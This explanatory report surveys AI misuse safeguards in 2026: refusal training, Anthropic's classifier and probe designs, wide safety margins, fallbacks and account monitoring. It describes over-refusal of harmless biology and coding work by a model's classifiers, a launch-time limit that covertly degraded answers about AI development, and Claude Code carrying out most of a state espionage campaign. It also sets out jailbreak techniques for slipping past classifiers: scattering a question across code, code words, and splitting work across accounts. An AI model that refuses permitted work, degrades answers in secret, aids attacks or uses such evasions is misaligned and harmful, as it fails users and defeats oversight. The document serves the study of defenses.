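OpenAI also loosens the restrictions for vetted cyber defenders, many of whom had faced high refusal rates from the leading models, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). OpenAI's Daybreak programme has two levels. When OpenAI expanded the programme in August 2026, Daybreak Blue gave its members GPT-5.6 Sol without the cyber guardrails that normally surround it. Daybreak Red gave its members a separate model, GPT-5.6-Cyber, for confirming that flaws are exploitable and for more advanced research.

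Daybreak Blue lets defenders do far more than standard Astra does. In OpenAI's tests, standard Astra completed 2.4% of tasks that required a proof-of-concept exploit, a small program showing that an attacker could use a flaw. With Daybreak Blue it completed 92%. On simulated attacks of the kind companies commission to test their own defences, the figure rose from 7.4% to 76.9%. Daybreak Blue still has limits, and Astra fully completed only 3.5% of requests in a separate test of advanced cyber work. These figures cover the safeguards as a whole, so they do not show how much of the blocking came from trained refusals rather than other systems.

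### The knowledge stays in the model

The increase from 2.4% to 92% also shows that the restrictions on standard Astra leave its ability to write exploits intact. Refusal training has the same weakness as unlearning, because it rewards the model for not using its knowledge rather than for losing it.

Refusals can hide dangerous knowledge from the developer. One of OpenAI's biology tests has 60 multiple-choice questions about practical know-how relevant to making biological weapons. Astra scored 63.3%, but it often declined to answer fully, and it would have scored 90% if OpenAI had counted those responses as correct. Its real ability is probably between the two scores. For some of its other biology tests, OpenAI avoids this problem by using a "helpful-only" version of the model.

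An attacker who can only send messages to the model has to find a jailbreak or split the work into requests that look harmless separately, but one who has the weights can fine-tune the model to stop refusing. This should be much easier than restoring knowledge that the developer filtered out before training, because the knowledge is already in the model and the attacker only has to change how it responds.

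Bengio and colleagues report that people have fine-tuned many open-weight models to disable their safeguards or carry out harmful tasks. Fine-tuning can also change behavior it did not target. In research that they cite, models fine-tuned to write insecure code also gave malicious advice on unrelated subjects.

A company that keeps its weights private can prevent others from removing the model's refusals, but only as long as nobody steals the weights. OpenAI encrypts the saved copies of Astra and restricts access to them, because a thief who removed the refusals would not need a jailbreak.

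## Classifiers that block requests or pass them to a weaker model

Attackers try to persuade models to answer requests they were trained to refuse, so developers of the most capable systems also run separate classifiers that check requests and answers. An attacker then needs a prompt that both gets a harmful answer from the main model and gets that answer past the classifier. Anthropic has published the design of two generations of its classifiers, built to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It describes the classifiers on Claude Fable 5 as an extension of that work.

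### The path of one request

Suppose a user asks Claude how to purify a restricted chemical. In the system described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), the first check is an input classifier, a language model fine-tuned to estimate how likely a request is to be harmful. It runs before the main model writes anything. If the estimate is above a threshold chosen by the developer, the main model does not answer.

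Another check uses the main model's own internal workings. As the model processes text, each of its layers turns every token into a long list of numbers, called activations. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, trained a probe to detect signs of harm in these numbers. The probe is a single weighted sum:

p = σ(w · a + b)

Here *a* is the list of activations from all layers at the current token, *w* is a list of learned weights and *b* is a learned constant. σ maps the result to a value between 0 and 1, so that *p* is an estimated probability of harm. The probe adds almost no computation, because the main model computes the activations anyway. For an open-weight model with 27 billion parameters, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would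 need about 8 billion.

The last check covers the model's answer. Users see the text as the model writes it, so a classifier that waited for the complete answer would act too late. Sharma and colleagues trained their output classifier to predict, after every token, whether the complete answer will be harmful. Once the prediction crosses a threshold, the software cuts the answer off, even mid-sentence. The cutoff therefore also depends on the software working correctly. During testing, an error let users receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had fired, which at first looked like a successful jailbreak.

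The user gets the full answer unless a check is triggered, in which case the system either blocks the answer or passes the request to a less capable model, called a fallback.

The 2025 design runs an input classifier and an output classifier on all traffic, while the 2026 design runs the probe on all traffic and a separate classifier only when the probe's score is high.

### Training data from written rules

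A classifier needs many thousands of labelled examples, and a company is unlikely to be able to collect that many real requests for help with nerve agents. Anthropic generates the examples from a "constitution", a list of plain-language rules that divides a subject into permitted and restricted content. In the constitution for chemical weapons, permitted content includes lists of common medications and explanations of high-school chemistry, while restricted content includes how to acquire, purify and scale up the production of restricted chemicals.

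The researchers give these rules to a language model that has had no refusal training. It writes requests that cover each category, then writes both harmful and harmless answers to them. A second model discards any refusals. Software then creates more examples by translating the existing ones, paraphrasing them and inserting them into known jailbreaks, and a model writes further attacks based on descriptions of existing techniques. The researchers add harmless requests collected from contractors and fine-tune the classifier on the whole set.

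Sharma and colleagues found that the rules on permitted content are essential for keeping false positives down. A classifier trained only on examples about chemical weapons might learn to treat any mention of a reagent as suspicious. Written rules also make the system easy to change, because the developer can edit a rule, generate new examples and train again. The drawback is that a language model generates the examples, so they may not match what users actually ask. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that data closer to real traffic could produce better classifiers.

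### What the 2025 classifiers stopped, and at what cost

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a whole class of harmful help. About 183 actively took part. Each had to find a single method of getting answers to ten questions about weapons of the four kinds. Sharma and colleagues estimate from usage logs that the attackers spent between 3,242 and 7,417 hours on the task. None of their 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions with at least half the detail that an unguarded model gives. Nine reports contained answers to more than six questions at that standard. The attackers got these mostly by rewording questions to look innocent, or by drawing out very long answers that happened to contain enough of the expected details.

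The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, too much for a commercial product. Sharma and colleagues then built a more practical version, with smaller classifiers, a longer list of permitted content and new thresholds. Its constitution covered only chemical weapons. In automated tests with jailbreaks not used in training, the model with classifiers blocked over 95% of attempts, compared with 14% without them. The classifiers raised the refusal rate on a sample of 5,000 real conversations by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model.

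The thousands of hours of human attacks therefore tested a different system from the one with the low refusal rate. With the prototype's wider constitution, the improved method refused about 1.74% of traffic, more than four times the added refusals of the version limited to chemical weapons. Anthropic later reported that a bug bounty on its first-generation classifiers had found one universal jailbreak.

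In a more informative test, the researchers replayed a tenth of the attackers' prompts against several set-ups. About 16% succeeded against a model with no safety training and 14% against one trained to refuse. An input classifier lowered the success rate to 2%, and the two classifiers together lowered it to 0.5%. Few prompts worked even on the model with no safety training because the attackers had written them to beat classifiers, often by making them sound harmless. At that time, classifiers stopped far more attacks than refusal training did. The gap may be smaller now that refusal training has improved as much as OpenAI reports for Astra.

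### A cheaper design that checks request and answer together

Attackers learned to exploit the gap between separate classifiers for requests and answers. In one kind of attack, the user scatters a forbidden question across a long piece of harmless code, one word per function, and tells the model to put the words together and reply. In another, the user sets up code words with the model. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with a riddle about capturing "winter's breath", which stands for hydrochloric acid. The answer resembles a fairy tale if a classifier processes it without the request.

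Such tricks also make the model perform worse. Two of these attacks lowered Claude Opus 4's score on a test of hard science questions from 74.2% to 32.3% in one case and 49% in the other. The gap worried the researchers because it suggests that attackers could find disguises that reduce the model's performance less.

They replaced the input classifier with an exchange classifier, which first processes the request and then keeps checking the answer in the context of that request. This closed much of the gap but cost 50% more to run. To reduce the cost, they ran a cheap classifier on every exchange and sent only suspicious ones to the expensive classifier. The cheap classifier doesn't refuse requests itself, so frequent false alarms are acceptable. In the final version, the probe serves as the cheap classifier.

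Training the probe raised a difficulty of its own. Each example has one label for the whole conversation, but the probe has to produce a score at every token. Two conversations can begin with the same harmless words before one of them turns dangerous, and ordinary training would push the probe towards 50% on the shared opening. Cunningham and colleagues averaged the scores over the latest 16 tokens, so that a single odd word could not set off an alarm, and then weighted each position when calculating the probe's error:

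uₜ = exp(zₜ) / Σₛ exp(zₛ)

Here *zₜ* is the averaged score at token *t*, before σ turns it into a probability, and the sum runs over all positions in the conversation. Positions with high scores get nearly all the weight. The probe can therefore give the harmless opening of a harmful conversation a low score with almost no penalty, but it is penalized heavily for even one high score in a harmless conversation.

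On about 7,000 recorded attack attempts, the probe did nearly as well as a separate classifier built from the small model Claude Haiku 4.5. It flagged harmless scientific requests more often, however. The two worked better together than either did alone, because they tended to make different mistakes. The final score for a suspicious exchange combines them:

z = 0.55 × z(probe) + 0.45 × z(classifier)

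In December 2025, the researchers tested this system on live traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in a shadow deployment, which scores traffic without affecting what users receive. The probe passed about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, and the full system flagged 0.05% of requests. The table compares the system with its predecessors. A high-risk flaw is an attack that got substantial answers to more than five of eight target questions.

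| System | Computing cost, relative to the older design | High-risk flaws found per million attempts | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage exchange classifiers | 27.8% | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5% | 5.1 | 0.050% |

If the older design increased the computation needed to run a model by about a quarter, as the 2025 version did, the new one would increase it by a little under 1%.

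The gain in security is less certain, because the rates come from very few flaws. Attackers found 13 flaws in the older system in 695,000 attempts, and one in the final system in 198,000 attempts over about 1,736 hours. At the older system's rate, they would have found about four flaws in that many attempts on average, and one or none about one time in nine. The three newer systems combined had 8 flaws in just under a million attempts, which is better evidence that checking the request and answer together helps. The comparison is still rough, since the systems protected different models, and Anthropic changed the questions and the bounties along the way.

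Most of the fall in refusals must have come from changes other than the new design, such as changes to the training data, the rules or the thresholds. Cunningham and colleagues compare their 0.05% refusal rate with the 2025 classifiers' 0.38%, but their retrained version of the older design had a rate of only 0.073%.

### The safety margin

Every classifier needs a threshold, and the developer decides whether to err toward blocking harmless requests or allowing harmful ones. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains how the company made that choice for cybersecurity. Fable 5's classifiers blocked clearly harmful requests, such as one to build a chain of exploits, and ambiguous ones, such as one to look for vulnerabilities. They also blocked a range of probably harmless requests, which Anthropic calls the safety margin. Anthropic made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any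 earlier launch.

A wide margin reduces the number of harmful requests that slip through by accident and gives some protection against deliberate attacks. A weak jailbreak may shift the classifier's judgement only slightly, in which case only the harmless requests in the margin get through. At the end of June, Anthropic put all the jailbreaks reported for Fable 5 by then in this minor class.

Because harmful requests are rare, it is easy to underestimate how many false alarms a classifier's safety margin causes. As an invented example, suppose that a model receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 100 are harmful, and that its classifier catches 99% of harmful requests and wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless ones. The classifier then flags 99 harmful requests and about 5,000 harmless ones. Only about one flagged request in 50 is harmful, even though the classifier is right more than 99% of the time.

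Now suppose that the developer widens the margin. The classifier catches all 100 harmful requests but wrongly flags 3% of harmless ones.

| Invented example | Narrow margin | Wide margin |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests caught, out of 100 | 99 | 100 |
| Harmless requests flagged | about 5,000 | about 30,000 |
| Flagged requests that are harmful | about 1 in 50 | about 1 in 300 |

The developer has stopped one more harmful request by inconveniencing about 25,000 more people. This may be justified if the request would have supplied the missing step for a biological weapon, but very hard to justify if it would have helped somebody break into a badly configured website. A better classifier reduces this tradeoff but doesn't remove it. One that caught 99 harmful requests and wrongly flagged only 0.05% of the rest would still raise about 500 false alarms, and five out of six flagged requests would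 be harmless.

### Claude Fable 5 at its launch

Anthropic says the classifiers that separate Fable 5 from Mythos 5 run on every request. From the launch on 9 June 2026, users received a notice whenever one of their requests went to Opus 4.8. *Behold Mythos!*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, reports that the system can be set to refuse these requests instead.

A fallback inconveniences a legitimate user much less than a refusal, since the user still gets an answer from Opus 4.8, which was Anthropic's best generally available model until that day. It also gives an attacker little extra help, because the attacker could have sent the same request to Opus 4.8 directly. A wide safety margin is therefore easier to justify than it would be if every false alarm led to a refusal.

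The classifiers covered broad areas. In cybersecurity, they targeted exploit writing and the other stages of an attack, such as reconnaissance and moving between machines inside a network. In Anthropic's own cyber tests, with the fallback turned off, the classifiers kept Fable 5 from making any progress, though nobody was trying to evade them. In biology and chemistry, where earlier models had blocked only a narrow set of weapons-related questions, Fable 5 fell back on most requests. The third area was distillation, in which someone collects a model's answers in bulk to train a competing model. Anthropic was concerned that a copied model could have much of the same ability but none of the safeguards.

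In Anthropic's early data, more than 95% of sessions had no fallback. But the fallbacks were spread unevenly across users, so a biologist could hardly use the model for work, while someone drafting contracts might never see one. The 95% figure is not comparable with the 0.05% of requests in the December trial, because a session can contain many requests and the earlier classifiers screened only for help with weapons.

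Anthropic knew that the settings were strict. Dianne Penn, its head of product management, described the company as "deliberately more conservative" at launch and expected fallbacks on harmless requests to become rarer (Axios, *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*). Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher who had joined Anthropic a month earlier, praised the model but called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch" (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*).

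The classifiers then became stricter for programmers when Anthropic restored Fable 5 on 1 July after a suspension. Anthropic added a classifier to block one reported way around the safeguards, and acknowledged that it would flag harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

### The biology update of August

The most obvious false positives were in biology. Users found that even school-level questions set off the classifier, as did questions about symptoms or laboratory results. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) confirms that the company launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked. It argues that the alternative was to delay the whole model for weeks or months while the company built a more precise classifier.

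The update of 7 August reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in Anthropic's tests. The company rewrote the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in detail, consulted internal and external experts, and retrained the classifier on newly generated data. Fable 5 could now explain a blood test or help a clinician with a case. Requests involving virology, toxicology or molecular design still went to a weaker model, by then Claude Opus 5, so Fable 5 remained unsuitable for professional research or drug development.

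Anthropic's examples show why this remainder is hard to release. Making a live vaccine requires growing the pathogen it protects against. Scientists developed captopril, a common drug for high blood pressure, after isolating components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash.

The announcement gives no rate of missed harmful requests before or after the change. Anthropic says only that it checked that the new classifier would "still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research content. Without that rate, outsiders cannot tell how much of the improvement came from a better classifier and how much from a looser one. In the invented example above, going back from the wide margin to the narrow one removes 83% of the false alarms without making the classifier any better at telling requests apart. The 85% figure alone is therefore no evidence of a better classifier, though Anthropic's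 account of the retraining makes one plausible, since separating blood tests from virology should not be difficult.

It is also unclear which requests the 85% covers. In August the figure referred to biology-related fallbacks in general, but Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, published with the next version in September, applies it to harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine. Professional biologists probably saw a much smaller change.

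### What Fable 5.1 allows

Fable 5.1 brought a similar relaxation in cybersecurity. Anthropic expects its cyber safeguards to intervene about 60% less often per session in Claude Code, its programming tool. Part of the expected reduction comes from a policy change that lets Fable 5.1 look for vulnerabilities in software, which the original Fable 5 was not allowed to do. Fable 5.1 still passes requests to a weaker model if they involve writing exploits, carrying out penetration tests or searching for flaws in compiled programs, whose source code the user does not have.

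Anthropic presents the 60% as a reduction in false positives, but it had previously meant to block some of those requests. In the file-server example, Fable 5.1 can now find the flaw for both the maintainer and a criminal who pastes in the same code, but it won't write the attack for either of them. The company has in effect decided that finding flaws in source code helps defenders more than attackers. The exception for compiled programs presumably follows from the same reasoning, because defenders usually have the source code of their own software, while attackers often do not.

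According to the system card for Fable 5.1, the safety margin remains wider than it might otherwise be because the model's cyber abilities have grown. Fable 5.1 triggers fewer false positives than Fable 5 did at launch, but Anthropic says its safeguards are still more likely to intervene than those of Opus 5. They can interrupt work that has nothing to do with hacking or disease. In a test of everyday computer use, both Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 scored zero on the tasks where the safeguards intervened.

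Anthropic also made distillation harder without using a classifier. Users with new API accounts can no longer edit the model's earlier replies while keeping the record of its reasoning. Distillers had used this publicly known trick to extract the reasoning, which is valuable for training a rival model.

### The hidden limits on AI development

At launch, Fable 5 also had a restriction that worked differently and applied to requests for help in building the most advanced language models, such as designing pretraining software, infrastructure for training across many machines, or specialised chips. Anthropic justified it in the system card by pointing out that recent models can speed up their own development. Anthropic's terms already forbade customers to use Claude to build competing models, and the company argued that enforcing this rule in the product would avoid helping the customers most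 willing to break it.

In these cases Fable 5 gave worse answers instead of falling back to Opus 4.8, and the user received no notice. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by thezvi, reproduces the system card's list of methods. They included prompt modification, which changes the text the model receives, and steering vectors, which are numbers added to the model's activations to push its behaviour in a chosen direction. The company estimated that the restriction would affect about 0.03% of traffic.

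The reaction was fierce, including from some people who usually sympathise with safety measures. Goldman reports that Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called the covert loss of access "appalling" and saw it as hostile to science. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI policy, called it "secret sabotage" and thought it strengthened the suspicion that AI companies use safety as an excuse for monopoly. Jeremy Howard, the head of the research group Fast AI, objected that Anthropic would keep using its best model for its own AI research while weakening everybody else's. Behnam Neyshabur, who had co-led Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, pointed out that medical researchers also build AI models and would get worse help with that part of their work.

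Secrecy makes a false positive much more harmful. A user who sees a fallback notice can rephrase the request, switch to another product or complain. A researcher who unknowingly receives a weakened answer may build on it or conclude that a sound idea doesn't work. Anthropic also loses complaints it could use to find the classifier's errors. Once a company admits to secretly weakening answers in one area, customers have reason to suspect it when they get poor answers in any other.

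Anthropic backed down within two days. A spokesperson apologised and told Goldman that the company had "made the wrong tradeoff". Anthropic revised the system card, and requests about frontier AI development now visibly fall back to an Opus model, as requests about cybersecurity and biology do.

The spokesperson also warned that users might see more false positives while the company refined the classifiers. A likely reason is that an attacker can see immediately when a visible fallback has been triggered, and can reword the request until the notice stops appearing. With a hidden limit, the attacker would have to judge from the quality of the answers whether the request had got through, which is slow and unreliable. A developer can make up for some of the lost protection by widening the classifiers' safety margin, but they will then also catch harmless requests about machine learning. Part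 of the increase may only be apparent, because users will notice mistakes that a hidden system would have concealed.

Making the restriction visible did not settle whether it should exist. *Behold Mythos!* argues that it should not, and compares it to Microsoft forbidding developers to use Windows to write programs that compete with its own. The comparison leaves out Anthropic's argument that a model that speeds up AI research is dangerous in a way that an operating system is not. Howard's objection, that the restriction leaves the most advanced research at Anthropic free to accelerate, is harder to answer. A block on writing exploits keeps them from attackers, but this restriction can make the public safer only if Anthropic is more careful with the model than the competitors it holds back. Anthropic would also have had a commercial reason to impose the restriction even without the safety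 argument.

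## Watching accounts and repairing safeguards that fail

Trained refusals and classifiers apply to one conversation at a time. An attacker can divide a hacking campaign into tasks that look like routine computer administration and request them over several weeks, from several accounts. To notice such a campaign, a developer has to record what its customers do and search the records for patterns. It also has to repair its classifiers when someone finds a way around them. In June 2026, the US government and Anthropic disagreed about how serious one such bypass was, and Claude Fable 5 went offline for more than two weeks.

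### How weak evidence adds up

A request to list a company's public web servers reveals almost nothing about the person who sent it. If the same account then asks how the company's login page handles wrong passwords, and later how to copy a large database over a slow connection, the three requests together are more suspicious than any of them alone. Bayes' rule gives the arithmetic:

odds after = odds before × r₁ × r₂ × … × rₙ

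The odds are the chance that an account belongs to an attacker divided by the chance that it does not. Each *r* is how many times more often attackers send a certain kind of request than other users do.

Suppose that one account in 100,000 belongs to an attacker, and that attackers send each of eight kinds of request five times as often as everyone else. After an account has sent one of them, the odds that it belongs to an attacker are only about 1 to 20,000. After all eight, the odds are about 4 to 1. But if the attacker spreads the eight requests evenly over four accounts, the odds for each are only about 1 to 4,000. The developer would have to work out that the four accounts belong together, perhaps from a shared payment card or repeated mentions of the same target.

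The formula assumes that each request is independent evidence, which is rarely true. A penetration tester, hired by a company to attack its own systems, may send all eight kinds of request in an afternoon for one innocent reason. A high score therefore justifies a closer look at an account more often than an automatic ban.

Developers do much of this analysis offline, after the model has answered. This cannot block the first harmful answer, but it gives slower models and human investigators time to examine an account's whole history. Developers can then use the results to sort accounts into risk levels and treat them differently. OpenAI, for example, applies a stricter refusal boundary to suspicious accounts. The most severe step is a ban.

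A banned user can open another account or move to another company's model. Developers therefore publish threat reports on the campaigns they find, so that others can look for the same behaviour. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) matches a year of Anthropic's investigations to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques. Its results cast doubt on the usual assumption that an attacker's technical sophistication and range of techniques show how dangerous that attacker is. This is probably because attackers can now get both from a model.

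### An espionage campaign and a group of biologists

Anthropic published its best-known threat report in November 2025, about a group it calls GTG-1002. The company had noticed suspicious activity in mid-September and concluded with high confidence that a Chinese state-sponsored group was responsible. The group had used Claude Code to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and had broken into a small number of them.

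The operators claimed to be a security firm doing defensive tests and gave Claude small technical tasks that looked routine on their own. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the work, with people stepping in at a few decision points. Over about ten days, the company traced the extent of the operation, banned the accounts, warned the affected organisations and worked with the authorities.

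The campaign is a clear example of harm that checks on single requests can miss. It also shows that monitoring can detect an attack late, since the group had already broken into some of its targets. The estimate of Claude's share of the work comes from Anthropic alone, and the report did not include the technical traces that outside investigators would have needed to check the account. Claude hindered the attackers at times by inventing login details or presenting public information as secret.

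The evidence of bad intent was much weaker in a biology case that Anthropic disclosed in September 2026. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that the company shut down several efforts by scientists to use Claude for research that could have contributed to biological weapons. According to Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research*, which draws on New York Times reporting, one researcher hid that they were working from a region where Anthropic does not offer Claude. Other requests came through a platform that served many life scientists, including virologists with ties to civilian and military institutions.

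One scientist wanted help with a grant proposal to modify the mosquito-borne chikungunya virus and study how it spreads and evades the immune system. Such work can have legitimate purposes, and Anthropic said it did not know whether the researchers meant any harm. It closed the accounts because the researchers combined sensitive work with attempts to hide where they were and what they were doing.

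Concealment is useful evidence, but it can have innocent explanations. A scientist in a region where Claude isn't supported has to hide their location to use it. A scientist whose legitimate questions keep triggering a biology classifier has a reason to disguise them, so a classifier that blocks too much may make honest users look more like attackers. The bans are not evidence that anyone was building a weapon, but Anthropic's decision to ban these accounts was probably reasonable, because the possible harm was so large and a banned researcher loses only one tool.

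### Thirty days of stored conversations

A developer can look for patterns across weeks of use only if it keeps records of that use. Before Fable 5, Anthropic let approved business customers use its models under zero data retention, which meant it did not store their prompts or answers except where needed to comply with the law or combat misuse. It still kept the results of its safety classifiers, but those are of limited use against an attack made up mostly of requests that no classifier flags as harmful.

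Anthropic began requiring storage of prompts and answers when it launched Fable 5. According to its *Covered Models*, the company keeps them for at least 30 days, then deletes them automatically unless it is conducting a safety investigation or the law requires it to keep them. The rule covers every Mythos-class model from Fable 5 and Mythos 5 to the 5.2 versions of November 2026, even when customers use them through another company's cloud service. Automated systems search the stored text for harmful content.

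Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* gives two main reasons for the rule. First, the most sophisticated misuse can extend over many sessions and accounts, so checking each exchange and discarding it immediately is not enough. Second, some attackers use login credentials stolen from businesses, and their activity looks legitimate until someone compares it with what the business normally does. Anthropic says it has never trained its models on business customers' data without explicit permission.

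Many customers accepted the reasoning but had trouble with the rule. A company that lets another firm store its data may have to notify its own clients and change its contracts. Rules also limit who may see lawyers' privileged documents, banks' market-moving information and drug companies' safety reports. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* attributes the later policy change to pushback from businesses and names Microsoft among the companies that reacted to the rule.

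Competition may have added to the pressure. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) describes Private Safety Processing, which OpenAI was testing with early customers in August. It looks for misuse across related interactions and sends OpenAI only a narrowly defined safety signal, while the customer keeps its zero-retention protections. The next day, according to The Stack, Sholto Douglas of Anthropic's technical staff said his company was working on a system that would run on the customer's own infrastructure.

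Anthropic announced this system, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, by early September. A customer can keep the stored conversations in its own cloud account, encrypted with its own keys. Anthropic's automated systems search a rolling window of these conversations for attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons and for signs of stolen credentials. They send warnings to the customer, whose staff investigate, so no Anthropic employee has to read the conversations. Anthropic charges nothing for the service, but the customer pays its cloud provider for storage.

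This design works well when the customer is a victim. A bank wants to know if a thief has its credentials or an employee is writing malware, and its security team can find out more than Anthropic could. The design works less well if the people reviewing the warnings are involved in the misuse. An attacker who uses credentials stolen from several companies may also leave only a small part of the pattern in each company's storage. Catching that attacker would require combining signals from different customers, and the announcement does not explain how the system would do this.

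Anthropic planned to introduce the system in phases during the autumn. In the meantime, it lets eligible customers use Fable 5 and its successors with zero retention for their own internal applications, while other users still have to accept the 30-day rule. The classifiers still check the zero-retention traffic, and Anthropic can withdraw the arrangement if someone misuses it. But until the new storage is ready, Anthropic has given up part of the long-term analysis it had described as necessary. The risk is probably modest because large regulated companies are unlikely attackers, but someone could use stolen credentials to exploit their access.

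### The path from a report to a repair

Monitoring may reveal that users are getting around a classifier, but developers also rely on outsiders to find weaknesses first. After Fable 5 returned in July, Anthropic invited security researchers to submit possible cyber jailbreaks through HackerOne, a service that passes reports of flaws to companies. The developer tries to reproduce the reported behaviour and compares the result with what people can already get elsewhere, to help judge how urgent the repair is. It then trains a new or improved classifier on examples of the behaviour and tests whether the jailbreak still works.

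A good retest needs more than the prompts in the original report, because the classifier may have learned to recognise their wording and still miss a slightly different version. It may also have become so strict that it blocks ordinary work, so the developer needs to test harmless requests too. Tests with single prompts can also miss harmful help that a model gives only after a user has gradually changed the context of a conversation, according to an Anthropic paper of November 2026 described in Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*.

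Outside testers have little influence over this process once they have sent in a report. Adam Gleave complains in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that developers listen but dispute how serious a finding is, set the timetable for repairs alone and do not guarantee that they will act. Gleave leads FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for many of the leading developers before release, so lesser-known researchers probably fare no better. He says OpenAI and Anthropic are the only leading developers with any concrete route for reporting jailbreaks.

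### The suspension of Fable 5

The first dispute of this kind to take a leading model offline began within days of Fable 5's release on 9 June 2026. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had helped test the model and approved its release. Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's partners in Project Glasswing, then found a way around the public model's cyber safeguards. According to Anthropic, they got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them.

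On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. The letter required the company to obtain an "individually-validated license" before exporting Fable or Mythos models to any destination or transferring them to any foreign person, "wherever located" (Bloomberg, 2026). US export rules can treat giving technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export, so the order covered foreign users in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees.

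The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check a user's nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone, including Americans. Its other models stayed available.

Just Security noted at the time that the government had published neither the order nor its reasons, so most of what is known about them comes from leaks and unnamed officials. The letter relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets the Commerce Department control emerging technologies essential to national security. According to a Reuters report carried by teiss, the government was concerned that the models might be diverted to foreign military intelligence. In Axios' *Scoop* (2026), an administration official says that the department acted after another company claimed it could jailbreak Mythos. Anthropic's account is about the safeguards on Fable 5, which runs on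 the same underlying model as Mythos.

Officials also complained about Anthropic's behavior. One told Fox Business that the company's unwillingness to address the problem had damaged trust (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) cites a Politico report that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily. If that is right, the order was partly a response to the company's refusal to act on its own.

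Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the government's letter gave no specific details of the security concern. According to TechRadar's *Anthropic’s Fable 5 is back after US shutdown it called 'a misunderstanding'*, Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a transparent process set out in law and based on technical facts. It also argued that nobody can yet make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks, so withdrawing a model over every narrow jailbreak could stop all new releases.

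The dispute over procedure continued after the models returned. S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, head of the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, told a House committee in July that other agencies had not formally reviewed the decision. He said no such review was required.

Anthropic's strongest technical argument was that other models could do the same tasks. In its tests, Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, could all identify the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report. Every model it tested could also write the one demonstration of an exploit, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a much smaller and older model. If these results are right, a foreign intelligence service could have used Kimi to find the same vulnerabilities and write the same exploit even with Fable 5 withdrawn.

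Anthropic ran this comparison itself and had an obvious interest in the outcome, but it named the models, so anyone with Amazon's examples could repeat the test. A more serious limitation is that the examples show only what the researchers happened to obtain. The same method might have worked on harder targets, which could reasonably have worried the government. Anthropic said that the method exposed no ability unique to Mythos-class models and that nobody had found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5. The government has not published evidence to the contrary.

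Anthropic called the bypass minor because it reached only routine defensive work inside the safety margin. That description fits finding the vulnerabilities better than it fits writing the exploit. In a July explanation of its classifiers, Anthropic lists finding flaws that other models can already find as low-risk, but developing exploits as high-risk work that Fable 5 should block. The safeguard therefore did fail, even if the resulting code gave an attacker nothing new.

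During the suspension, Anthropic's technical staff at first met officials almost every day, according to Freifeld. The company also trained the classifier that made Fable 5 stricter for programmers. It was trained against the behaviour in Amazon's report and blocked the method in over 99% of cases. Anthropic says that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a testing body within the Commerce Department, examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extremely strong.

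On 26 June, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a group of US organisations, which Bove puts at more than 100 companies and federal agencies. On 30 June it withdrew all the controls. In Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, Lutnick attributes the decision to an evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by the models. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July.

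The 99% figure shows that Anthropic repaired the reported weakness, but not how well the classifier would stop a different method. The repair interrupted programmers more often, and if weaker models could do everything in Amazon's report, it gave the public little extra protection. Its main benefit may have been to make the government willing to lift the order.

### Scoring a jailbreak

The dispute was hard to settle partly because the industry had no agreed way to say how serious a jailbreak was. At the end of June, Anthropic proposed four criteria, which it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners:

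- **Capability gain:** how much uplift the jailbreak gives an attacker.
- **Breadth:** how many different targets or kinds of attack it works for.
- **Ease of weaponisation:** how little effort and skill someone needs to turn it into a working attack.
- **Discoverability:** how easily an attacker can find or obtain the method.

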